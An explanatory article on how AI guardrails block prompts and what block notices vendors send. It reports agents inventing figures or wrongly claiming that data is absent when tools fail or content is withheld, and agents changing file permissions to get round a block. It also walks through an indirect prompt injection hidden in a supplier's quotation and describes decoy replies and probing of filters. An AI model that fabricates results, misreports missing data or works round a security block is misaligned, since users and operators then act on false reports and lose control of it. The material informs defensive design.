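# Whether and how AI security systems should tell the sender that a prompt was blocked

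## What happens when a security system withholds a prompt, and who can be told?

Companies that run chatbots and other AI services often place a filter between users and the large language model that writes the answers. The filter is a separate component, often a small AI model, that inspects text going to or from the main model and can withhold it. Vendors call these products guardrails, safety classifiers or AI firewalls. A *block* occurs when the filter withholds all or part of a prompt or answer.

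When a security system blocks a prompt, the operator of the service has to decide how to respond to the *sender*, which may be a person at a browser, an application, or an AI agent using software tools to complete a task. A *block notice* is any indication to the sender that a block occurred. A notice that explains the block helps an honest user fix the problem, but it may also help people who are *probing* the filter, which means sending many prompts to learn from the replies what gets through.

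Suppose a manufacturer has set up an assistant for its staff. An employee in purchasing asks which suppliers have raised their prices this year. The assistant searches the company's files, finds five relevant documents and prepares to pass them to the model along with the question. One of them is a price quote emailed by an outside supplier. It contains hidden instructions that a human reader would probably never notice, meant to make the model do something the employee did not ask for. The filter detects the instructions and blocks the document.

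Security specialists call this an indirect prompt injection. Microsoft, which sells a filter named Prompt Shields, calls it a document attack and lists the attacker as a third party, whereas in a "user prompt attack" the attacker is the user. The employee here did nothing wrong and would benefit from knowing that the supplier's file has a problem. But because the employee sent the prompt, a reply designed with attackers in mind goes to the employee instead of the attacker.

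### From the sender to the model and back

The employee's question is a small part of what the model receives. The *prompt sequence* is everything the service sends to the model for one answer: the company's standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, retrieved documents, results from tools and the new message. AWS's *Concepts*, part of the Amazon Bedrock documentation, describes a request to the filter as an ordered array of messages, each labeled with its origin, and says that some of the filter's findings include the number of the message they refer to. So a filter can sometimes locate a problem as well as detect it. Without the location, a service could hardly tell the employee which document contained the problem.

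According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service first checks the input against all of the customer's policies in parallel. If the input filter intervenes, the service discards the model's run and returns a message that the customer configured in advance. Filters often decide whether to block a prompt by comparing a score with a threshold. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested a filter that gives each prompt a probability of being harmful, and blocked everything at 0.5 or above. The question "What is suicide?" scored 0.59 and was therefore blocked.

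Some blocks involve no judgement about the text. Redpanda's *How Guardrails Work* describes a gateway between applications and models whose filter "fails closed", meaning the gateway rejects a request when it cannot complete a check. A notice that the sender broke a policy would then be false.

A prompt that passes the input filter reaches the model, which may answer it or decline in its own words. An agent may also call tools, and a security system can intervene at each call. Microsoft supports four intervention points for agents: the user's input, the call to a tool, the content that the tool returns, and the final output. The supplier's quotation could well arrive as content from a search tool, some time after the employee's harmless question has passed inspection. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these filters, also describes guardrails that work while the model is running and look for signs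 of an attack in its internal states.

The output filter runs last and checks the answer before the sender sees it. It can replace the whole answer or mask part of it, such as a customer's personal details.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari's experiment gives an idea of how many prompts stop at each point on this path. They put 970 test prompts, 720 labelled harmful and 250 safe, through a system with a small language model and filters on both sides. The input filter blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and passed those below 0.3 directly; for scores in between, the model wrote an answer and the filter then checked it. The system blocked 662 prompts at the input and 13 at the output, the model refused 15, and 280 were answered. Nearly three quarters of the test set was harmful by design, so the proportions would be very different in ordinary traffic. A sender who sees only "I can't help with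 that" cannot tell whether the system blocked the prompt at the input, the model refused it or the system blocked the answer at the output.

A filter can detect a prompt without blocking it. A *flag* is the internal record that a prompt triggered the filter, whether or not the sender is told. For models, Microsoft lets customers choose between "annotate", which lets the request continue, and "annotate and block". *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "shadow mode" that Uber uses when it introduces a filter, in which the filter observes live traffic but enforces nothing.

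### How much the filter withholds

In the simplest case, a filter blocks the whole request, and the employee gets no answer about any supplier. It can also withhold only part of the request.

A security system can withhold just one document. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), the system protecting its Gemini assistant blocks the response if all the files or emails involved contain malicious instructions, filters out the malicious ones if only some do, and lets the response through unchanged if none do. Under this rule, the employee gets an answer based on the other four documents and a notice that Google excluded some content for security reasons. TrueFoundry, whose product also sits between applications and models, documents a filter that blocks the entire request if even one document is bad, though the message indicates whether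 the attack was in the user's prompt or in a document. Google's rule keeps the assistant more useful, but it produces an answer that looks complete when it isn't, so the notice matters more.

A security system can withhold one turn of a conversation and keep the earlier exchanges. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says developers must remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the block, or clear the history, because otherwise the refusals will continue.

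A security system can also withhold the rest of an answer that the sender has started reading. Many services stream text as the model produces it, so an output filter may find a problem after part of the answer has appeared. Redpanda holds streamed text from most model providers in batches and releases each batch once the filter allows it. If a batch fails, the caller receives a preset message in its place and the stream ends, but the earlier batches have already been delivered. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to treat such partial output as incomplete and discard it. Because the sender sees the answer stop, no service can entirely hide this kind of block.

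### Blocks, model refusals and mistakes

A *model refusal* is a refusal that the model itself writes. It can look exactly like a filter's block to the person reading it. A filter runs separately from the model, so it can attach a label to its decision. Anthropic labels its filters' blocks this way, while its models' own refusals arrive as ordinary text.

Software has trouble recognising a refusal written as ordinary text. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted model refusals by searching the answers for 14 typical phrasings. Without any filter, they counted three refusals in the answers to the 250 safe prompts. One author read the three and found that one was a good answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

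The confusion also distorts judgements about how well filters work. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) is named after three values for the share of refusals credited to a guardrail that actually came from it. Two of the filters in that study accept only text, and the test set-up dropped any image before calling them, so neither could have stopped a harmful image.

A filter can block a legitimate prompt (a *false positive*) or let through one it should have blocked (a *false negative*). Moving its threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Cognetti and Krishnamachari found that a single input filter with a threshold of 0.5 cut the share of harmful prompts answered from 73.2% to 2.4%, but raised the share of safe prompts left unanswered from 1.2% to 10.8%. The filter accounted for 24 of the 27 unanswered safe prompts, and the model for the other three. The safe prompts came from XSTest,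 a benchmark whose prompts are designed to sound alarming (one asks how best to choke an opponent in judo), so 10.8% is far too pessimistic an estimate for everyday office questions. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filter models on another benchmark and again found very different trade-offs between the two errors.

Whether a prompt counts as legitimate depends on what the operator built the service for. At Uber, blocking an innocent request for medical advice from a ride-booking assistant may count as correct if the team has chosen to reject questions outside the assistant's job. Pal and colleagues define a false positive as the rejection of a query that fits the assistant's intended purpose. A correct block therefore doesn't prove bad intent. The purchasing employee, for example, was blameless even though the filter classified the document correctly.

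Better engineering will reduce these errors but cannot eliminate them for every policy. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite string of text. It proves that a computable filter for such a model can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, a filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The theorem gives no error rate, and the algorithm does exist for many narrow policies, such as a list of banned words.

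The share of blocked prompts that are legitimate depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and that a filter catches 97% of attacks while wrongly blocking 1% of legitimate prompts. Out of 100,000 prompts, it will block 97 attacks and 999 legitimate requests. About nine in ten block notices would then go to legitimate users, even though most engineers would call the filter good. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies wherever attacks are rare.

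### Who can receive the news

At least five recipients can learn of a block, and the operator can tell each of them something different.

Most prompts reach a model through an application, so the application usually receives the security system's response first. That response may be a detailed label or almost nothing. In TruLens' *Blocking Guardrails Quickstart*, a tutorial for developers, a function returns an empty value when the filter blocks its input. A program that isn't written to handle this may crash, try again, or show the user a blank space.

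What the end user sees is up to the application's developer, who can pass on the provider's reason for the block, rewrite it in friendlier language or leave it out. The user may therefore get no explanation even when the provider sends the application a full one.

The organisation's administrator can often see more than either. Microsoft's audit records for its Copilot assistants include one marker for each document the assistant opened, showing whether Microsoft detected an injection attack in it, and a separate marker for each message, showing whether the user tried to jailbreak the model (talk it out of its rules). Because the markers are separate, an administrator at the manufacturer could see that the attack came from the supplier's quotation and not blame the employee. Microsoft also describes a way to send these events from the audit log to the tools that the company's security analysts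 use to search for threats.

The provider's safety staff work for the separate organisation that supplies the model or the filter. They look for abuse across many customers. Microsoft, for example, lists abuse monitoring alongside content filtering among its controls. These staff would learn little from a single blocked quotation but a good deal from finding the same hidden text in the files of forty companies.

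The *audit log* is a protected record of prompts, decisions and actions that operators and investigators consult later. It can keep details that the system withholds from the sender. Redpanda's gateway, for example, sends the caller a preset message, but for checks that the gateway runs itself, the audit log records the block and the guardrail responsible.

### Five possible replies

The choice of what to tell the sender comes down to five options, which an operator can partly combine.

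| Reply | What the sender receives | What the purchasing employee would see |
|---|---|---|
| Specific reason | A block notice that gives the cause | "We left out one supplier's quotation because it contains hidden instructions." |
| Generic refusal | A refusal with no cause | "Sorry, I can't help with that request." |
| Silent block | No notice of the block; perhaps a deliberately weakened answer | A list of price rises from four documents, with no mention of the fifth |
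| Fallback | An answer from another model, usually a less capable one | An answer from the second model, with or without a note about the switch |
| Decoy reply | A harmless answer written to look as if the blocked request had succeeded | Text suggesting that the hidden instructions had worked |

Notices that give a specific reason vary in detail. Google's notice mentions security and excluded content, and TrueFoundry's message distinguishes the prompt from the document, but neither fully describes what the filter found. In Amazon's service, the customer writes the preset message, which can be a generic refusal or something more informative.

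Falling back to a weaker model suits some blocks much better than others. Anthropic offers this for requests that its safety classifiers decline. It reasons that safeguards should match each model's capability, so a request that is too risky for a very capable model may be acceptable for a weaker one. The response names the model that answered, which serves as notice of the fallback. This reasoning fails for the supplier's quotation, because hidden instructions are no safer when a weaker model reads them. The operator would have to remove the document before using the fallback.

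Decoy replies exist mainly in research and patents. *HoneyTrap* (2026) describes a defence with a component that tries to make attackers believe they are close to success while giving them nothing useful. The security company HiddenLayer has applied for a patent on a related design, and IP Author's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Output Obfuscation* reproduces the application. A proxy detects a malicious prompt, obtains the model's answer anyway, has a second model rewrite it under "obfuscation instructions", and returns the result to the requester. Both designs treat the requester as the attacker. In the purchasing office, the attacker is somewhere else and may never see the reply, so the decoy would mislead the employee.

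## What do AI services tell the sender today?

The large AI providers all document some form of block notice, but the notices differ in most of their contents, including whether they report the block as an error. An application normally reaches a model through an API, an interface for requests from other software. Each reply begins with an HTTP status code, a three-digit number that shows the result of the request. A code of 200 means success, and 400 means the server rejected the request. Labelled fields follow, some meant for software and some for people.

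The table compares what Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Google and the data company Databricks return to applications. The last two rows cover workplace tools. AIDR, from the security company CrowdStrike, checks what employees type into AI websites, and Slack is a chat service with built-in AI features. The details come from the companies' documentation, which they revise often. A dash means that the company documents nothing for that column or that the column does not apply.

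| Service | Status code | Reason for software | Text for people | Partial output | Severity or confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | 200 | `refusal`, plus a category or null | Anthropic's explanation, or null | Possible | – |
| OpenAI API and Codex | Error (API) | `cyber_policy` (API) | "This content can't be shown" (Codex) | Possible when streaming | – |
| Azure OpenAI, blocked prompt | 400 | `content_filter` | Short error message | No | Four levels, if switched on |
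| Azure OpenAI, blocked answer | 200 | `content_filter` | – | Yes when streaming, otherwise rarely | Four levels, if switched on |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Normal response | `guardrail_intervened` | Customer's own message | Possible in one streaming mode | None in AWS's sample trace |
| Gemini, Interactions API | 400 | `safety`, `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content` or `blocklist` | Google's error message | No | – |
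| Gemini, `generateContent` on Google Cloud | Normal response | Block reason or finish reason | – | No | Probability and severity, for answers |
| Model Armor in front of Gemini | Normal response | `MODEL_ARMOR` | List of the filters violated | No | – |
| Model Armor, called directly | Normal response | One verdict per filter | – | – | Confidence level |
| Databricks Unity AI Gateway | 400 | `BAD_REQUEST` | Name of the guardrail | No | Only in the log |
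| CrowdStrike AIDR | – | Request ID | Standard or custom banner | – | – |
| Slack AI | – | – | AI-generated reply | – | – |

### Error or normal response

When one of Claude's safety classifiers blocks a request, Anthropic returns status 200 and an ordinary response whose `stop_reason` field contains the word "refusal". This is technically reasonable, since the server did receive and process the request. But monitoring software that counts only error codes could show no errors while users were getting nothing but refusals, so Anthropic advises developers to track refusals separately. Its batch service, which runs many requests together, also lists a refused request as "succeeded". Anthropic uses status 400 for input that fails its validation checks.

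According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, returns error 400 when it blocks a prompt. When it blocks an answer, it returns status 200 with the value `content_filter` in the field that gives the reason the answer ended. An error for the whole request would be wrong in that case, because an application can request several alternative answers at once and the filter may remove only one of them. The wording is less precise than the codes. Microsoft's sample error for a blocked prompt reads "The response was filtered", although the prompt triggered the filter.

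Two interfaces to Google's Gemini models report blocks differently. The Interactions API, covered in Google's *Safety settings*, always returns a 400 error, whether the filter blocked the prompt or the answer. On Google Cloud, the company's platform for businesses, the `generateContent` method returns a normal response with the answer missing. Sample code in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* prints the text of a blocked answer as "None". A developer who moves an application from one interface to the other has to rewrite the code that detects blocks.

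OpenAI sends an error with the code `cyber_policy` for two different reasons. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models that the company rates High or Critical for cybersecurity risk. For most customers, the error means that OpenAI has temporarily withdrawn access to the model because suspicious activity passed a threshold, so the latest prompt may be unrelated. Customers with "zero data retention", an arrangement that limits what OpenAI stores, can also get the error because a single request looked suspicious. In that case, the developer might reasonably look at the latest prompt.

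Software between the application and the provider can change the status code again. AWS's filter returns a normal response when it blocks a prompt. But agentgateway, a gateway that can call the same filter, returns a 403 error ("forbidden") by default, with the customer's message in the body. An application behind that gateway would need different logic to recognise the block.

### Categories and catch-all codes

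Anthropic attaches one of five categories to most refusals by Claude's classifiers:

- `cyber` covers requests that could enable cyber harm, such as writing malware.
- `bio` covers biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods.
- `frontier_llm` covers help with developing competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict.
- `reasoning_extraction` covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer.
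- `general_harms` covers everything else in the usage policy.

Anthropic acknowledges that benign work can trigger four of the five. The exception is `reasoning_extraction`, but many honest developers probably trigger it too, because a common cause is the answer format they request. A template with a field named "reasoning", or a scratchpad section for the model to fill in first, can be enough. The wording that triggers the refusal may also be in the application's standing instructions or a tool's description. An end user who sees this refusal may have typed nothing relevant to it, and only the developer can fix the problem.

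Some refusals fit none of the categories. The category and the explanation are then both null (empty), which Anthropic describes as a normal, permanent value. Developers therefore have to write a fallback sentence for users, since a program that only displays the explanation would show a blank. Anthropic also advises developers to detect refusals from the stop reason, which is always present, instead of from the category.

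Google's codes have similar gaps. In the Interactions API, `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content` and `blocklist` always refer to the input, but `safety` can refer to the input or the model's response. The sample message for `safety` includes the instruction "modify your input and retry", which is poor advice if the problem was only in the response. On Google Cloud, a prompt can come back with the reason `OTHER`, and the entry for that reason includes a note that Gemini does not support all languages. Someone writing in an unsupported language could apparently get the same code as someone whose prompt broke a rule.

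Model Armor, Google's separate filtering product, gives much more detail when a customer places it in front of Gemini. The sample reply in Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* lists harassment, dangerous content, and prompt injection and jailbreak as the filters the prompt violated. It also attributes the block to a "Floor Setting", Google's term for the minimum protection across a whole project. An administrator would find that useful, but an employee wouldn't know what it meant.

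### Scores

Few services return a number, and the numbers measure different things. Google distinguishes the probability that text is unsafe from the severity of the harm if it is. In its documentation's example, a filter might rate "The robot punched me" as more likely to be unsafe, while a reader might consider "The robot slashed me up" more severe. The Gemini API blocks based on probability, while the default method on Google Cloud uses both probability and severity.

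Google Cloud also gives the most figures. Its example of an answer blocked as dangerous content includes a probability of 0.95422274 and a severity of 0.43398145, along with both scores for the three categories that did not cause the block, although the same documentation describes the scores as rounded to one decimal place. The sample responses for blocked prompts contain only a reason.

Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes optional labels that rate hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high, rather than with a decimal score, and record whether the filter acted. For attacks on the model, the label is only true or false. If the supplier's quotation from the purchasing example went through this filter, the application could learn that it contained an indirect attack but would not get a severity level.

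An application can also call Model Armor directly and handle the result itself. Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* shows that the result includes a verdict for each filter, sometimes with a confidence level such as "high", but no message to show the sender.

Databricks tells the sender which guardrail blocked a message, but not the confidence score behind the decision. According to Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, a language model evaluates each message and returns a decision with a confidence between 0 and 1. Databricks blocks every flagged message, however low the confidence, and logs the score if the customer has enabled logging. The sender would therefore not learn much from the score about why the message was blocked, though an administrator could use it to find doubtful blocks.

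AWS provides extra detail in a "trace", which the developer has to request. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* gives the example of a service that refuses to discuss heavy metal. The trace for a blocked question names the forbidden topic and the action taken, but doesn't include a score.

The trace matters more when the filter masks personal details instead of blocking. AWS reports `guardrail_intervened` in both cases, so an application that checks only this field could throw away a usable answer. Developers can tell the two apart only by reading the trace, which also contains the original names and email addresses that the filter masked. AWS therefore warns customers to treat the trace as sensitive data and keep it out of their ordinary logs.

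### Who writes the words

Some providers supply a sentence that developers can show to end users. Anthropic's sample explanation is "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." Anthropic may change the wording at any time, so it tells developers to display the text but not write programs that depend on it. It also encourages them to write friendlier messages, so two applications built on Claude could explain the same refusal differently.

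AWS customers write separate messages for blocked prompts and blocked answers. In the heavy metal example, someone who asks for a playlist of heavy metal songs is told that the service can't answer questions about the subject. If someone asks for a list of all genres of rock music, the question is allowed but the answer is blocked, and the user sees "Sorry, the model generated an answer that mentioned heavy metal music." This makes it clear that the user did nothing wrong. Both messages appear where the model's answer would normally be, so in a chat window they look as if the model wrote them.

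Databricks' customers also write part of the notice, perhaps without realising it. The error has a fixed form that includes the guardrail's name, such as "Request blocked by input guardrail 'Unsafe content'", and customers choose the names of their custom guardrails. A name that an administrator chose for internal use will therefore appear in the error.

OpenAI's guidance for the rollout of GPT-5.6 describes a two-stage process for notices in Codex, its coding agent. The user first sees "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time", with an offer to retry on a faster but less capable model. Nothing has been blocked at this stage. If the answer passes the check, it continues as normal, and if it fails, the user sees "This content can't be shown".

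Neither message gives a cause. The trigger may be the current request or response, or a high volume of recent cybersecurity or biology requests on the account. In the second case, the checks can temporarily run on every request, whatever its subject, so a programmer could get the notice while fixing a spreadsheet because of earlier security work. Older versions of the notice were more specific: "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". The new wording sounds less like an accusation but gives the user less information. OpenAI says a notice does not by itself mean it has found a violation. It suggests narrowing the request and, if a clearly benign one keeps failing, sending the request ID and the exact message to support.

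In Codex, the user decides whether to retry with a weaker model, and OpenAI promises that the control will not switch models silently. With Claude, the developer sets up the fallback to a weaker model in advance. When a switch happens, the response includes a marker that gives both models' names and the refusal category, but the end user learns of the switch only if the application displays the marker.

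Workplace filters have a further difficulty because they often work on top of someone else's website. CrowdStrike's AIDR runs in the browser and shows a banner saying "Malicious Prompt was detected and blocked" when it blocks a prompt. The banner doesn't have to explain the case, because it includes a request ID that the employee can give to support, who can look into it. An employer can turn the banner off or replace its message, for example to link to the company's AI policy or explain how to request an exception.

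What remains on the screen then depends on the website. ChatGPT leaves a blocked prompt in the chat history with no answer under it, and the user can't remove it. Claude's site doesn't add the prompt to the conversation. Without the banner, an employee would probably mistake either for a website fault. AIDR can also replace sensitive details before a prompt leaves the browser, and the website may reveal the change by itself. In CrowdStrike's example, an employee asks ChatGPT "Do you know the Muffin Man?" and then sees the name in the question replaced by a placeholder.

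Slack has AI write the reply in most cases. If an employee asks Slackbot, its assistant, who their most unproductive colleague is, Slackbot will reply that it can't answer and may suggest a different question. A generated reply can fit the question better than any preset message, but it has no fixed wording for software to recognise. Slack's guidance also mentions no reference number that an employee could give to an administrator. An administrator may be able to help, because Slack lets administrators choose between three filter settings, and only the strictest is specifically intended to block questions that profile colleagues. HiddenLayer's US patent 12,111,926 also has a model write the reply, but the claims quoted by IP Author describe only a rewritten answer or a block on the requester's network address, and don't mention telling the requester about either.

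### Partial answers

When a filter blocks an answer partway through, Google Cloud clears the answer's content. Azure OpenAI usually does the same when the application requested the answer in one piece, although Microsoft warns that a long answer may occasionally come back incomplete. When the answer is streamed, Azure sends each segment as it is ready and stops when it reaches the blocked content. OpenAI's `cyber_policy` error can also arrive mid-stream. AWS lets the customer choose between holding each piece of text until the filter has checked it and sending the text while the check continues. The second option is faster but may show the user text that the filter then rejects.

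With Claude, the user may read a single answer written by two models. This can happen when a classifier stops a streamed answer partway and the developer has set up a fallback on Anthropic's servers. The second model continues from the text already sent, and only a marker in the response shows where it took over. If the application asked for the whole answer at once, Anthropic discards the partial text and the second model starts from the beginning.

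### When the filter does not run

The absence of a notice does not always mean that a prompt passed inspection. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request through unfiltered with status 200. The response includes an error message that the contents were not filtered, but the developer has to look for it. Google's platform also skips the check when Model Armor is unreachable or fails, and Google Cloud warns that this can occasionally expose unscreened text. Databricks instead blocks the request. Its error message shows whether the cause was a timeout or a policy violation, and which guardrail failed, so an honest sender can tell that rewording the prompt won't fix a timeout.

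Even when they are working correctly, some filters do not check everything that reaches the model. When a developer attaches AWS's filter to a conversation in the standard way, it does not examine the results that tools return. Google's integration of Model Armor with Gemini does not support documents such as PDFs, which customers have to submit to Model Armor separately. In either set-up, the hidden instructions in the supplier's quotation could reach the model, and the purchasing employee would get no notice because the filter did not check the file.

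## What happens to the rest of the conversation when one part is withheld?

When a filter blocks a whole request, the sender gets no answer, and the notice only has to explain why. A partial block is harder to report because the conversation continues. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the application resends the earlier turns with each new message. If the filter removes a message or document, the sender's copy of the conversation no longer matches the model's, and the model bases every later answer on its incomplete copy. A useful notice has to identify the missing part, because that part may still matter several turns later.

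### A four-turn example

Suppose the purchasing employee has this conversation with the company's assistant:

1. The employee asks which suppliers have raised their prices. The assistant lists four, including one called Hartley.
2. The employee asks for the list in order of size, and Hartley comes out on top.
3. The employee pastes in an email from Hartley and explains that Hartley has cancelled its increase, so it should come off the list. The email contains hidden instructions, and the filter withholds the whole message.
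4. The employee asks for a letter of complaint to every supplier on the list.

Without a notice, the employee sees the third message with nothing under it, probably assumes a glitch and moves on. What happens at turn four depends on whether the application kept the third message in its copy of the conversation. If it dropped the message, the model writes to all four suppliers, and Hartley gets a complaint about an increase it has already cancelled. If it kept the message, it resends the hidden instructions with the new request, and the filter will probably block turn four as well. The employee may then conclude that the assistant isn't allowed to write complaints.

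With a notice that the email caused the block, the employee can simply type the one fact that matters and leave the email out.

| At turn four | Without a notice | With a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Assumes the assistant has read turn three | Knows it hasn't, and can restate the fact |
| Application | May still hold the blocked message and send it again | Can delete the message and mark the gap |
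| Model | Has turns one, two and four, with no sign of a gap | Has the same turns, plus a note about the gap if the application adds one |

A banner on the employee's screen does not change the model's copy of the conversation. If the employee then writes "as I said, leave Hartley out", the model has no earlier statement to refer to unless the application has added a line about the missing message.

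Models sometimes make up information that is missing from a conversation. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) describes a travel assistant that never ran its flight search at turn one, so the model had no flight records. When the user asked at turn two for flights under 30,000 points, the model made up two. When the user raised the limit at turn four, it made up three more. No filter was involved, but a silent block would have left the model with the same gap. Another version of the assistant showed an empty table in the same situation, which at least gave the user a reason to try again.

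### Repairing the history

Of the remedies Anthropic gives developers, removing turn three suits the employee much better than clearing the whole history, because it keeps the list from turns one and two. Rephrasing would also keep the fact about Hartley, but the employee usually has to do it, which requires a notice. Anthropic's sample code takes the simplest option, deleting every message, and prints a line about the reset for the developer. If an application copied this code and didn't tell the user, the whole conversation would still be on the screen, but the model would no longer have any of it.

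When the application discards a partial answer, it should remove the fragment from both the screen and the history. Otherwise, the employee could ask about a sentence that is no longer in the model's copy of the conversation.

Developers can also keep the blocked turn and have a fallback model answer it, so the text of the conversation stays complete. The history then includes the marker that Anthropic adds to show the switch. If the first model wrote nothing, the marker comes at the start of the answer.

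The application has to send this marker back in the same place on later turns. Anthropic uses the marker's position to check the models' recorded reasoning. If the marker has moved or is missing, Anthropic rejects any request that includes reasoning from before and after the switch. A developer who deletes the marker as clutter could therefore break the conversation.

The application keeps the text before the marker but drops the first model's reasoning and any tool calls that the application itself was supposed to run. If the switch happens partway through a streamed answer, the second model receives only the text of the partial answer, so it can continue a sentence without having the reasoning that led to it.

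For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic sends later turns of the same conversation straight to the fallback model if the application still has fallback switched on. This avoids a refusal that would probably recur on every turn. These later turns carry no marker because no model has declined them. For example, if a classifier declined turn three, the response to that turn would include a marker, but the same fallback model's response to turn four would not. An application that notifies users of the switch only when it receives a marker would therefore show the notice once and not on the turns that follow.

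Developers can avoid this by reading the name of the answering model, which every response includes. They should also expect the model to change, because Anthropic does not guarantee the routing and may try the original model again at any time. Agents that delegate work to other agents need extra care, because the fallback setting does not carry over to model calls made while a tool is running. A subagent can therefore receive a plain refusal even though the main agent has a fallback.

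### When the chat page shows a different conversation

The mismatch is harder to repair when the filter and the chat page belong to different companies, as with CrowdStrike's AIDR.

According to CrowdStrike, ChatGPT shows the original form of an edited prompt until the answer arrives, then replaces it with the version the model received. Claude's site currently does the same. CrowdStrike warns that some sites may keep showing the original, so the answer may seem to ignore details clearly visible in the question.

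ChatGPT never makes this correction for a blocked prompt, because no answer arrives to trigger it. In the four-turn example, the employee could scroll up at turn four, see the Hartley email still in the conversation and reasonably assume that the assistant had read it, with only the banner to indicate otherwise.

### When an agent doesn't know that something is missing

An AI agent has even less information than the employee, because it usually sees only what its tools return. If a filter removes Hartley's email from search results, the agent may report that Hartley never replied.

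*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem with commercial data services. Some services returned an empty result instead of an error message when they didn't recognise a search term. Across 94 test runs that ended with an empty result, the models told the user that no matching data existed in 41% of runs, including 28% in which they gave no caveat. They invented a figure in 12%. In control runs where the service returned real data, they didn't falsely claim that data was absent. The researchers are affiliated with the company that carried the calls to these services, though the finding doesn't obviously favour it.

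An agent can make more errors with incomplete data than with none. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents tasks with files, databases and web services, and made some of the tools fail. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported a total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. In a controlled comparison, the agents gave wrong or unsupported answers in 35% of runs after a misleading partial result, about 20% after an empty one and 16% after an explicit denial. They completed 60.5% of tasks correctly after a denial and 42% after a partial result. Most tasks had another legitimate route to the answer, but an agent had little reason to look for it unless it knew something was wrong.

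Whether a tool's response is labelled a success or an error can matter as much as its content. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested an older Gemini model with tools that never returned a usable value. When the tool reported an error, the model gave no dishonest answers. When the tool reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of the model's answers were dishonest, including some that presented the placeholder as the answer. A filter that masks part of a document can easily produce the same combination of a success label and a missing value, so it is safer to report the withheld value to the agent as a failure.

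Sethi and colleagues cut the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87% by requiring the model to state, before answering, whether it had obtained a usable value. This works only if the model can detect the problem. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never make up values, but the instruction did not help when results were partial, because the agents hadn't detected that anything was missing.

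Even a clear notice may not stop a model from answering without the withheld material. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed the relevant Wikipedia articles from a search tool and had it say that it had found nothing reliable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined to answer only 3.2% of the questions and mostly answered from memory. They were right fairly often because the questions concerned public facts, but memory would not help with a supplier's private quotation.

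The risk is greater when an agent acts on its conclusions, for example by issuing a refund. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) withheld one decisive record from three agents, which still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of cases. A general warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect. For actions like these, the operator needs a separate check that stops the action.

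### What an agent does when told "blocked"

An agent that knows about a block may try again. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared two replies to forbidden tool calls, using five Qwen models in simulated customer service. One reply said only that the system had not run the call. The other also gave the rule the call had broken and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. The longer reply reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. It also raised the number of denied actions that the agents later completed properly from 34 to 48, which was still only 9.1% of the denied actions.

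An explanation doesn't help much if the filter gives the same one every time. *MENTOR* (2026) includes a trace in which a filter other than its own blocked all 50 of an agent's calls, including harmless lookups, and gave the same reason each time, even when it was incorrect. MENTOR's own filter suggests a specific call that the rules would allow.

Agents may also look for a way around the block. In some of Kaynar and colleagues' tasks, file permissions prevented the agent from reading a file, and the test system stopped it from changing them. When the researchers allowed agents to change the permissions, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The benchmark counts this as a successful repair, but it would be a bypass if a security filter had withheld the file. If the notice reads only "permission denied", the agent can't tell whether the file was blocked deliberately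 or because of a fault it should fix.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested a notice that does make this clear. A coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the ordinary error message, it made an average of 7.7 requests with one model and 3.8 with another, and it wrote a file of made-up results in a third to a half of runs. When the researchers added a note that retrying would not help and that the agent should tell the user, the agent made one request and reported the problem in each of the 12 runs. The test was small, with six tasks per model.

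The position of the note can matter too. Woo and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after an unfixable error 95% of the time when the failed call stayed in its history. It stopped only 2% of the time when they removed the call and attached the note to an earlier message. It always stopped when they kept the call and put the note in a new message at the end. Most other models showed little difference between the last two arrangements.

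Removing a blocked turn also deletes the agent's record of what it has already tried, which complicates the advice to remove it. An application can avoid this by deleting the blocked content and putting the notice in a new message. Averaged across models, this led to the correct next step only two to four percentage points less often than keeping the failed call.

A notice should recommend different next steps for an ordinary fault and a deliberate security block. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) found that agents told only the cause of a missing permission or a rate limit gave up without fixing it in at least 89% of trials. Naming the login tool raised recovery from a missing permission to 53%. Giving up is a poor result for an ordinary fault, but it may be exactly what the operator wants after a security block. A sample notice in *From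 Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) requires the agent to stop calling tools and explain to the user why it can't comply.

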